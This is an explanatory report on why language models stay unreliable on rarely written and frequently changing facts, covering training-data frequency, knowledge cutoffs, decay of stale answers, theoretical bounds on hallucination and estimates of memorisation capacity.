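# Why rare and frequently changing facts stay unreliable as language models scale

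## What makes a fact rare, and what makes it changeable?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use products built on such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts. These products will almost certainly name the capital of Germany correctly, but they may well get a village museum's opening date or booking number wrong. This is because the text from which the model learned may have contained very little about the museum, and what it did contain may be out of date.

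Rarity and change both lead to fluent wrong answers, so it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model learns facts.

### How a fact gets into a model

Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. They train it on an enormous collection of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure doesn't label any sentences as facts. But if the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" appears often in the text, the network gradually learns to assign a higher probability to "Berlin" after the first five words, because this improves its predictions.

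A model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could predict it only by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and gives the example of a founding year between 1500 and 2025. That year is one of roughly 500 possibilities, so it takes about 9 bits to specify. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, that is the capacity of two or three parameters.

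A single founding year takes little capacity to store, but there are a great many such facts, and a model cannot work them out from anything else it has learned. It can multiply 17 by 23 without having memorised the product, but if training did not store the year a particular village museum opened, the model can only guess.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training ends. The developer usually publishes a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026. People keep using models long after their cutoffs. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and promises not to retire it before September 2027, when its training data will be more than a year old. In September 2026 the company also still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model with a cutoff of February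 2025, a year and a half earlier. Published cutoffs can also overstate how recent a model's knowledge is. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates a "reliable knowledge cutoff" from the date at which the training data ends, which is sometimes later. For a given subject, the effective cutoff, the date where the model's knowledge ends, is often earlier than the stated one.

A language model uses parametric recall when it answers from its parameters alone. With retrieval, software searches the web or a database when the user asks a question and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model then composes an answer from those documents, without any change to its parameters. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that retrieval moves "the burden of memorization" out of the model and into a searchable index, which its operators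 can update without retraining anything. A single product often combines both methods; OpenAI, for example, lists web search as a separate tool for GPT-6 Astra. A user who sees only the final answer may not know which method produced it.

### Rarity

Some things appear in text far more often than others, in a fairly regular pattern. In ordinary English, the most common word, "the", makes up nearly 7% of all words, and the second most common, "of", makes up about half that. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n. Real collections of text depart from this rule, especially for the most and least common items, but it is a good approximation of how often people write about different things.

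Suppose a training collection mentions a million organisations, and the best known appears in a million documents. Under Zipf's law, the tenth appears in 100,000 documents, the thousandth in 1,000, and the hundred-thousandth in only ten. Nine out of ten organisations rank below that point, and together they receive about 16% of the mentions, while the hundred best known receive 36%.

Those 900,000 organisations are the long tail, the many entities and facts that each appear only a few times in the training data. Badhe and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed definition of the term. Their own includes minority dialects, specialist practice and events after the training cutoff, which they call the "New Tail". That definition is too broad here, because a model has no data on an election held after its cutoff, however widely the election was reported. In this report, a rare fact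 is one that few training documents state.

A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. For example, the direct phone number of the Louvre's lost-property desk surely appears in few documents. Researchers can seldom count the documents that state a given fact, so they tend to measure the subject's fame instead. Li, for instance, sampled many test questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Such measures will miss rare facts about famous subjects.

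Li connects the Zipf pattern to model size through a frequency threshold. In this account, a model has memorised the facts that appear more often than its threshold but not the rarer ones, and a model with more parameters has a lower threshold. In practice the boundary is gradual. The invented organisations show why larger models are slow to cover rarer facts. A model with a threshold of 1,000 documents would have memorised a thousand organisations. Lowering the threshold to 100 documents would require it to store ten thousand, and lowering it to ten would require a hundred thousand. That is a hundred times as many as at the first threshold, but 90% of the organisations would still be missing.

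### Volatility

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). When a fact changes, the subject and relation stay the same and a new object replaces the old one. Some triples cannot change. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022), a study of databases built from such triples, treats birthplaces and people who have died as inherently stable. A volatile fact, at the other extreme, is one whose correct answer changes often.

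Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted the 4,409 test questions in *CRAG* into four groups by how quickly their answers change. Some answers change within seconds (Costco's share price), some as often as daily (the time of tonight's basketball game), some no more than yearly (the winner of last year's Grammy award), and some never. Just over half of the questions had answers that never change, though the share ranged from 76% for films to 21% for finance. *CRAG* also rightly varied how well known the subjects were, because a fact can be rare or changeable without being both.

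| | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated in many documents** | The capital of Germany | The head of government of Germany |
| **Stated in few documents** | The founding year of a village museum | That museum's phone number |

The capital is easy because it appears often in training text and rarely changes. The head of government also appears often, but all of that text predates the cutoff, so even a million documents about one chancellor don't help once another has taken office. The museum's founding year doesn't change, but it appears in too little text for the model to have learned it. The phone number is both rare and changeable, and wrong phone numbers are among the errors that users of AI products encounter.

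*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that changeable facts are harder for language models even when they are not rare. It put about 47,000 queries on widely known subjects to six models of some seven billion parameters each, and scored the overlap between each model's words and the recorded answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The models scored between 48 and 59 on relations with one permanent answer, but between 17 and 32 on relations whose answers change. This gap is hard to attribute to obscurity because the subjects are well known. Having several correct answers over the years does not seem to explain the whole gap either, since the models still scored between 45 and 51 on relations with several permanent answers, such as the countries that border a given country. These models are old and small, and today's would score higher on all three kinds of relation.

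### Stale answers and fabricated answers

Scores of this kind don't distinguish stale answers, which were once correct, from fabricated ones, which never were. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates them by comparing models' answers with dated records of who held each post. Its examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model for which the paper used a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, the model gave a stale answer, Tom Wolf, who had left office the year before. Asked who coached the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named Bilić. That answer appears to be fabricated, because he is not in the club's recorded history. However, Elbadry and colleagues point out that a gap in the records would make a stale answer look fabricated.

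Models give stale answers for more than one reason. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so the model had learned the right name, but it later became outdated. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain, an answer that was already out of date before September 2022. Newer information could have been in the training data, but the model either never learned it or failed to produce it.

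Many researchers don't separate these two kinds of error and call any false output a hallucination. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) includes "outdatedness hallucination" among its types, meaning answers that were once correct but are now obsolete. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) uses the same label. The broad usage does little harm when counting errors, but it hides a difference in how easily users can catch them. A user who checks a fabricated phone number will probably find no trace of it, while one who checks a stale number may find it on several old web pages and become more confident in it.

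### Putting rarity and volatility together

A simple formula combines the two dimensions. The chance that a remembered answer is right today is roughly

q × exp(−t/L)

Here q is the chance that the model recalls the fact as it stood at the effective cutoff, t is the time since then, and L is the fact's mean lifetime, the average time one answer stays correct. Rarity lowers q, and volatility shortens L.

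The exponential comes from assuming that the fact is equally likely to change on any day, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay on any day. If the fact lasts L days on average, the chance that it changes on a given day is 1/L, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − 1/L. The chance that it stays unchanged for t days in a row is therefore (1 − 1/L)^t. Unless L is only a few days, this is very close to exp(−t/L), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −t/L.

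Here t is 18 months, about the age of Haiku 4.5's stated knowledge in September 2026. The lifetimes below and the two values of q are illustrative.

| Fact | Mean lifetime L | Chance of surviving 18 months | Chance of a right answer if q = 0.5 | Chance of a right answer if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year of a museum | Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Head of government | 4 years | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
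| Promotional ticket price | 2 months | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |

More parameters can move a fact from the column for q = 0.5 towards the column for q = 0.9. That solves all or nearly all of the problem for the founding year. But the survival column depends only on how much time has passed and how the world changes, so adding parameters doesn't alter it. A model with perfect recall of every head of government at its cutoff would, 18 months later, be wrong about three in ten of them. For the ticket price, better recall helps too little to notice. Newer training data or retrieval can help here because they reduce t. An answer taken from a web page is as old as the information on the page, regardless of the age of the parameters.

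The formula is a rough guide, and its weakest assumption is that facts change at a constant rate. Many posts have fixed terms. If every head of government served exactly four years and the cutoff fell at a random moment within the term, the chance of no change in 18 months would be 0.63 instead of 0.69. The formula's figure is close enough on average, but quite wrong for a leader who took office the week before the cutoff and would certainly still be there. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) classifies questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate is steady or depends on the circumstances. The formula also doesn't allow for an old answer becoming right again. *The Dawn After the Dark* illustrates an outdated answer with a model that names Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden, but that answer has been correct since January 2025.

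Elbadry and colleagues tested the constant-rate assumption directly. For each fact, they counted how often the answer had changed before a model's cutoff, took that as its rate, and used the same exponential to score how likely the fact was to have changed since. For the 92% of queries where the fact had changed at least once before the cutoff, the score was useful but far from precise. It ranked a fact that had since changed above one that had not about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For the other 8%, the recorded rate was zero, so every fact received the same score and the method did no better than chance. Rare facts seem especially likely to fall into this second group, because estimating a fact's lifetime takes a series of dated records, and there may be only one record of a village museum's phone number.

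## How much does accuracy depend on how often a fact was written down?

In the formula above, q is the chance that a model recalls a fact as it stood at the effective cutoff, and it depends heavily on how many training documents state the fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured this relationship in models with publicly downloadable training data, and much of the later work on rare facts builds on its results.

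### Counting the documents behind a question

The questions, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", came from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find the documents that answer a question, so for this one Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A document that mentions both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact.

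The researchers counted using entity linking software, which finds the names in a text and works out which person, place or thing each one refers to, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" can be treated as the same man. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers linked the questions and their accepted answers in the same way, then looked up how many documents contained each pair. They attributed counts of zero to linking errors and dropped those questions, so the results don't cover facts that no document states.

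The count is rough. The researchers checked one document by hand for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 therefore probably includes about ten documents that give the answer.

The models then answered the questions by parametric recall. The two main families were GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Accuracy rose with the document count in every model. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy roughly doubled, from about 25% when the count was around ten to more than 55% when it was around 10,000. The researchers also tested GPT-3, but OpenAI had not published its training data, so they estimated the counts from a smaller open collection and put the results in an appendix.

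### Testing whether the documents cause the accuracy

This correlation might also arise because questions about obscure subjects are harder, for instance because people word them less clearly. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators on Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. That counts only partly against this explanation, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their accuracy shows that the answers were easy to find on the page, but not that they were easy to know without it.

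For a better test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the entity in a sampled question and the entity in its answer, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty could not explain a difference in accuracy. The second model did much worse on questions that had many documents before the deletion. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

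The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. This made it slightly worse overall, which may account for a little of the drop. The experiment removed all of a question's documents at once, so it is good evidence that the documents matter, but the evidence for how accuracy changes between ten documents and 10,000 is still only correlational.

### What the 2023 results implied about scale and retrieval

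Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay close to a straight line. Reaching human accuracy on that line would take more than 10^18 parameters, nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as its example, which is a thousand times smaller. Both figures come from extending the trend far beyond the models tested, on the assumption that only size changes. Later work models size and topic frequency jointly.

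The researchers also expected only small gains from collecting five times as much text, and they found that different collections covered much the same facts. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by document count in five collections, the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A new web collection would mostly add documents about facts that the old ones already covered well.

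Retrieval looked more promising. GPT-Neo models became far more accurate when given the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and they did best on questions about the rarest facts, as people had. In a more realistic test, a standard keyword search supplied three paragraphs. The models were more accurate with these paragraphs than without them at every document count, and they improved most on questions about rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding relevant paragraphs for those questions.

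### Famous subjects with obscure facts

Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the subject alone, which is easier than counting those that mention both subject and answer. Over all questions, this simpler count also tracked accuracy, but the relationship vanished among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents. A subject's fame had predicted accuracy only because famous subjects tend to share more documents with other entities, including the right answer, so fame does little for facts about them that are rarely written down.

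Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Head-to-Tail* that accuracy was low even on very popular subjects. They generated 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, leaving out attributes that change. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity, using views or votes if available and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. The "head" is the most popular entities that together account for a third of total popularity, the "torso" accounts for the next third, and the "tail" is the rest. More than 99.9% of titles in the film database IMDb are in the tail when ranked by votes.

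GPT-4 answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. Even on the most popular tenth of the head, it reached only 46.0%. In one error, it named Balliol as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. Trinity is well known, but few people could name its sister college, which is Churchill College, Cambridge. The models could also reply "unsure", so lower accuracy did not always mean more wrong answers. GPT-4 gave that reply more often as subjects became rarer, and its share of wrong answers fell from 23% in the head to 16% in the tail, while Llama 2's rose from 30% to 39%.

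Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between how common a relation is in a database and how accurately models answer questions about it. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on more common relations and 36.8% on less common ones, while ChatGPT scored 18.6% and 22.3%. They suggest that databases often record uncommon relations for famous entities, about which there is plenty of text. How common a relation is in a database is a poor guide to how often people have stated a particular fact, and so is the fame of the subject.

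### When a wrong answer appears more often than the right one

A model can get even a well-documented fact wrong when the subject appears more often with another answer. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, sentences to complete and counted how many of its training documents mentioned each subject together with each possible answer. For the owner of Bell Labs, GPT-J chose Google over Nokia. Its training data had 1,744 documents that mentioned Bell Labs and Nokia, but 5,167 that mentioned Bell Labs and Google.

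In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The figure reached 95% for facts whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject. Much of that rise is arithmetic, since almost any wrong answer would then appear with the subject more often than the right one. But even for the rarest facts, the wrong answers appeared on average in about a quarter of the documents that mentioned the subject, which is better evidence that GPT-J was choosing words that often appeared with it. Kang and Choi also tried a method that used no language model and picked the candidate that appeared with the subject in the most documents. With the choice limited to plausible answers for each relation, it got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J.

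*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) explains that a model relying on this shortcut ignores the relation in the question. Such a model would give the same city for where someone was born and where they died.

### Measuring rarity when the training data are secret

Developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to estimate how rare a fact is, and the usual measures are all incomplete.

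| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer together | Documents in an open collection that mention both | Whether they state the fact, and what the secret collection adds, removes or repeats |
| Name count | Appearances of the subject's name in an open collection | Indirect mentions, shared names, and differences between facts about one subject |
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | Subjects without a page, and differences between facts about one subject |
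| Recorded claims | Statements about the subject in a database such as Wikidata | How often anyone repeats those statements in text |

Page views are widely used because they are free and easy to collect. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared them with name counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a model whose developers publish all its data. The average rank correlation was 0.76 across 2,000 entities of five types. They interpret this as strong agreement, but the way they chose the entities inflates the correlation. For each type, they took the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned of 5,000 candidates, leaving out those in between. A measure that separated those two groups but ordered the entities within each at random would score 0.75.

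Within each group, page views correlated with the counts at 0.41 among the most mentioned entities and 0.10 among the least mentioned. Page views can distinguish famous entities from obscure ones, but they barely help to rank obscure ones against each other. When Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo which of two entities was more popular, its ranking correlated with the counts at 0.31 among the least mentioned entities. That correlation is still weak, but this method needs no access to the training data.

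Page views can't measure the popularity of many obscure things, because those things have no Wikipedia page. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, of which fewer than one in ten had an English Wikipedia page. Popularity also varies by language. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. Counting how often a name appears has a different problem, because several things can share a name, as the eight Colorado Rivers in English Wikipedia do.

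Indirect mentions are also hard to find by searching for names. A page about an American footballer may call his club "the team" or "Buffalo", which is also a city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained small models on the labelled text. Searches using these labels stayed more than 97% precise, while the precision of searches by name fell as low as 27%. The models correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test with subjects of varying fame, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

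Researchers also define the long tail differently. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, ranked entities by number of recorded claims and used a cut-off based on the 20% that account for 80% of all claims. In the general-knowledge part of *Head-to-Tail*, the head is only the top 1.3% of entities. An entity a tenth of the way down the ranking could be in the head by one rule and the torso by the other, so scores for "the tail" from different papers are not directly comparable.

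### Newer models

Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Facts about these change little, so few of the errors are likely to be outdated answers. They used page views to divide the entities into head, torso and tail. Software split each response into 20 to 35 statements on average and checked them against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of statements in English that the entity's own page supported.

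| Subject | Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Rivers | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Natural disasters | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Natural disasters | Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Car models | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Car models | Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Some unsupported statements may be true, because obscure rivers have short pages that can leave out facts a model gets right. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's tail score rose slightly for rivers, to 0.53 at most, but fell for disasters and for car models, where it dropped as low as 0.55. A separate check on river lengths avoided the problem of missing evidence. GPT-5's lengths were off by an average of 10% for head rivers and 17% for tail rivers, while Llama's were off by 7% and 63%. GPT-5 has clearly learned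 much more about obscure rivers than the smaller model, though it still does worse on them than on famous ones.

*Head-to-Tail* found that GPT-4 left more questions about rare subjects unanswered, and newer results for GPT-5.4 look similar. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped 600 entities by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts it supplied, rose from 0.24 in the group with the fewest statements to 0.39 in the group with the most. Its precision, the share of its own claims that were right, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, with precision rising from 0.51 to 0.63. For some models, then, rarity mostly leads to missing information, which a test that counts only errors would overlook.

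Models also make many errors about popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped subjects by page views and found correct recall in 5% of cases in the lowest group and 52% in the highest. Wrong answers based on the model's associations with the subject, much like GPT-J's answer about Bell Labs, made up another 14% of cases in the highest group but only 1% in the lowest.

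### Differences between countries

People write far more about some countries than others, so models' recall should differ between countries. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for each of about 200 countries. It measured error as the gap between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. The error averaged 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

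Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data plays a large role, but they did not count documents, and error correlated only weakly with a country's population (−0.14) or GDP (−0.19). Some of the gap may come from the statistics used. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so that figure is easy to guess, while a small miss on a poor country's very low carbon emissions produces a large relative error. Some answers were probably also out of date, since 13 of the 20 models came closest to the 2021 figures.

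Later evidence on geography is mixed. *TiEBe* (2025) reports notable gaps between regions and languages in models' recall of major events. Braslavski and colleagues found no clear pattern by continent, and GPT-5 scored lower on European rivers (0.45) than on African ones (0.55).

One comparison in *WorldBench* suggests that much of the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries comes from what models fail to recall, rather than from what is missing online. When Cohere's model could search the internet, its average error fell from 0.42 to 0.23, and the difference between the income groups with the highest and lowest errors shrank from 0.15 to 0.02.

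## Why does training leave rare facts unreliable?

The number of relevant documents in the training data predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. The reason is partly statistical, since no training collection states every fact, and a model that learns to imitate text will guess at the missing ones. Having too few parameters may also contribute, though a rough calculation suggests that large models have room for a great many rare facts. For facts that the training data state a few times, the learning process probably matters more. A model partly forgets each fact before the fact appears again in training, and common facts can displace similar rare ones.

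### Estimating what the training data leave out

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often facts missing from a collection of text would come up, without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different local councillor's. The estimated chance that the next such statement will be about someone new is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, which here is three in ten.

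We can see why this works by removing one of the ten statements at random and treating it as the next to arrive. The other nine already cover the person if the statement is about Einstein or Curie, but not if it is about a councillor, which happens three times in ten. Turing was estimating what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that a new observation will be something absent from the sample.

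The method doesn't require knowing how many people exist or how often text mentions them. The estimate is very rough with ten statements but improves quickly as more are added. For a million independent statements, the guarantee used in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts the estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily get rid of singletons. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that in data with a Zipf-like pattern, a constant fraction of the entities often appears only once, however large the collection grows. They give the notes of public meetings as a likely source, since these are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

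### From missing facts to fabricated answers

Kalai and Vempala used Turing's estimate to calculate how often a model must make things up. They deliberately chose ideal conditions, in which the world never changes, the training documents are independent samples, and each document contains at most one fact and no errors. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch and where, so a model cannot work out an unseen one from the others. Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones, and the training data does not make any unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

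The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to a model that generates statements: on average, the statements it generates with a given probability must turn up equally often in the text it is imitating. Under these conditions, for almost any training set,

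rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For lunches, H is so much larger than F that the third term nearly vanishes, and √n is large for any modern collection. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model that writes such posts will invent about half of them.

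Intuitively, if half of the true statements that people make are missing from a model's training data, a calibrated model has to generate statements missing from that data about half of the time. Almost all such statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the rest.

This version of the argument covers a model that writes freely, without a question to answer and without the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. In their arbitrary-facts model, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data consist of N questions, each with either the right answer or "I don't know". Whatever the training method, with at least 99% probability,

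error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, excluding examples that say "I don't know", and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m is 364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability with how often those answers occur in the text.

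Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a singleton rate of 20%, for which they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum is lower and depends on the amount of data. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18.9%. With a million, it gives only 7.7%, because the third term is still large. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. With a billion examples, some training method achieves an error rate of no more than 20.0%, so the minimum could not be raised much.

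The method that achieves this memorises every birthday in the training data and picks a random date for everyone else, so it correctly recalls even the singletons, the birthdays that appear only once. The number of singletons indicates how many other facts the data never mentioned, and the unavoidable errors fall on those missing facts, not on the singletons. Real models do often get singletons wrong, but that needs a different explanation.

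### Why the bound holds

The proof uses the language model as a classifier. Given a question and a possible answer, the classifier labels the answer correct if the model assigns it a probability above 1/m, and wrong otherwise. The test set is half correct answers and half randomly chosen wrong ones.

Suppose the training data never gave a person's birthday. The true date has no connection with anything the model learned, so mathematically we can treat it as if it were drawn at random after training ended. The classifier can only guess on a question about that date, and it is wrong half the time on average.

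Kalai and colleagues then show that a model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, apart from the small terms in the formula. The factor is two because correct answers make up half of the classifier's test. The classifier is wrong about half the time on unseen questions, so a calibrated model gets nearly all of them wrong when it answers them. By Turing's estimate, the share of questions that are unseen is about equal to the singleton rate.

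### What the theorems leave open

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never gives a wrong answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly calibrated and says "I don't know" far more often than the text it was meant to imitate. Abstaining keeps a model from making up a birthday, though it still can't supply the correct one.

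The theorem applies most directly to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. This training encourages calibration. If a model gave its favoured answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, and less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Developers could use that further training to teach a model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead.

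The models of 2025 often guessed at facts they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The error rate in the theorem also weights each question by how often it occurs in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts many times more than that of a councillor whose birthday appears once. People who use an AI product to look things up may ask about obscure subjects more often than the training data covers them, since they already know the famous facts. The product's error rate would then be higher than the singleton rate suggests. Stale answers would add more errors, because the theorem assumes that answers never change.

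Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework to ask whether a model could avoid false statements just by giving up calibration. Suppose that at most one in a thousand of the statements absent from the training data is true, and that each is equally likely to be true. Then, on average, at least 99.9% of the unseen statements a model produces are false, whether or not it is calibrated, because a model with no information about which ones are true cannot choose among them better than chance.

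Das and Srivastava also show that more data cannot by itself eliminate false statements as long as the model continues to make new statements of this kind. Kalai and Vempala's bound had left that possibility open because, under its weaker assumptions, it became useless once the training set grew large enough. The new result is limited to arbitrary facts, which matters because a model that multiplies two numbers it has never seen together also goes beyond its training data and may well be right. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's mistakes, which the framework leaves out, could reduce false statements without stopping innovation.

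Their experiment is less informative than the proof. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said could not be reviews. But that judgment tests whether a text makes sense rather than whether it is true.

### Does a model have enough room?

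None of this explains why models make mistakes about facts that appear several times in their training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of books and articles, since most real titles appear in many documents. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model's parameters also have to hold many other kinds of information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity with invented people, because the amount of information in real text is hard to measure. Each person had a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject and an employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. The random choices made the amount of information easy to calculate, and it came to 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. A program turned these details into short biographies. It had 50 sentence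 templates for each detail and put the sentences in a new order each time, so the same facts appeared in constantly changing text.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models of between one million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to ten million people. To measure how much each model had stored, they looked only at its predictions for the words that carried the facts, such as the name of a city. With 1,000 exposures per fact, meaning that training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. The shape of the network made little difference in either case. After some further training on questions and answers, the models could state a person's birthday when asked, which shows that they had not just memorised sentences.

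Morris and colleagues measured a higher capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li, 3.6 bits per parameter, but on an easier task. Their models, which had at most 20 million parameters in the main capacity tests, trained for a million steps on random sequences and only had to predict those sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect facts with names. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that memorised random labels. Capacity estimates therefore differ more than fourfold, depending on what researchers ask a model to memorise and how they train it.

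Even the low estimates leave room for many rare facts. A ten-digit phone number is one of ten billion possibilities, so it takes about 33 bits to specify. Storing 200 million of them would take about 6.6 billion bits, or 3.3 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Actual phone numbers need somewhat less, because area codes and other rules exclude many combinations.

The model must also link each number to a name. By Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, learning which N of N₀ possible names are in use takes about log₂(N₀/N) bits per name. If there are 10^15 possible combinations of business name and town, this adds 22 bits to each phone number and brings the total to about 5.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number in DeepSeek-V3.

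These figures assume 1,000 exposures to each number and a model that learns nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested training text that was one eighth useful biographies and seven eighths what they call "junk". The last column of the table applies their results to the 200 million phone numbers, excluding the capacity needed to store the names.

| Training text | Exposures per fact | Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed |
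|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 1,000 | 2 | 3.3 billion |
| Useful text only | 100 | 1 | 6.6 billion |
| One-eighth useful | 1,000 | 0.77 | 9 billion |
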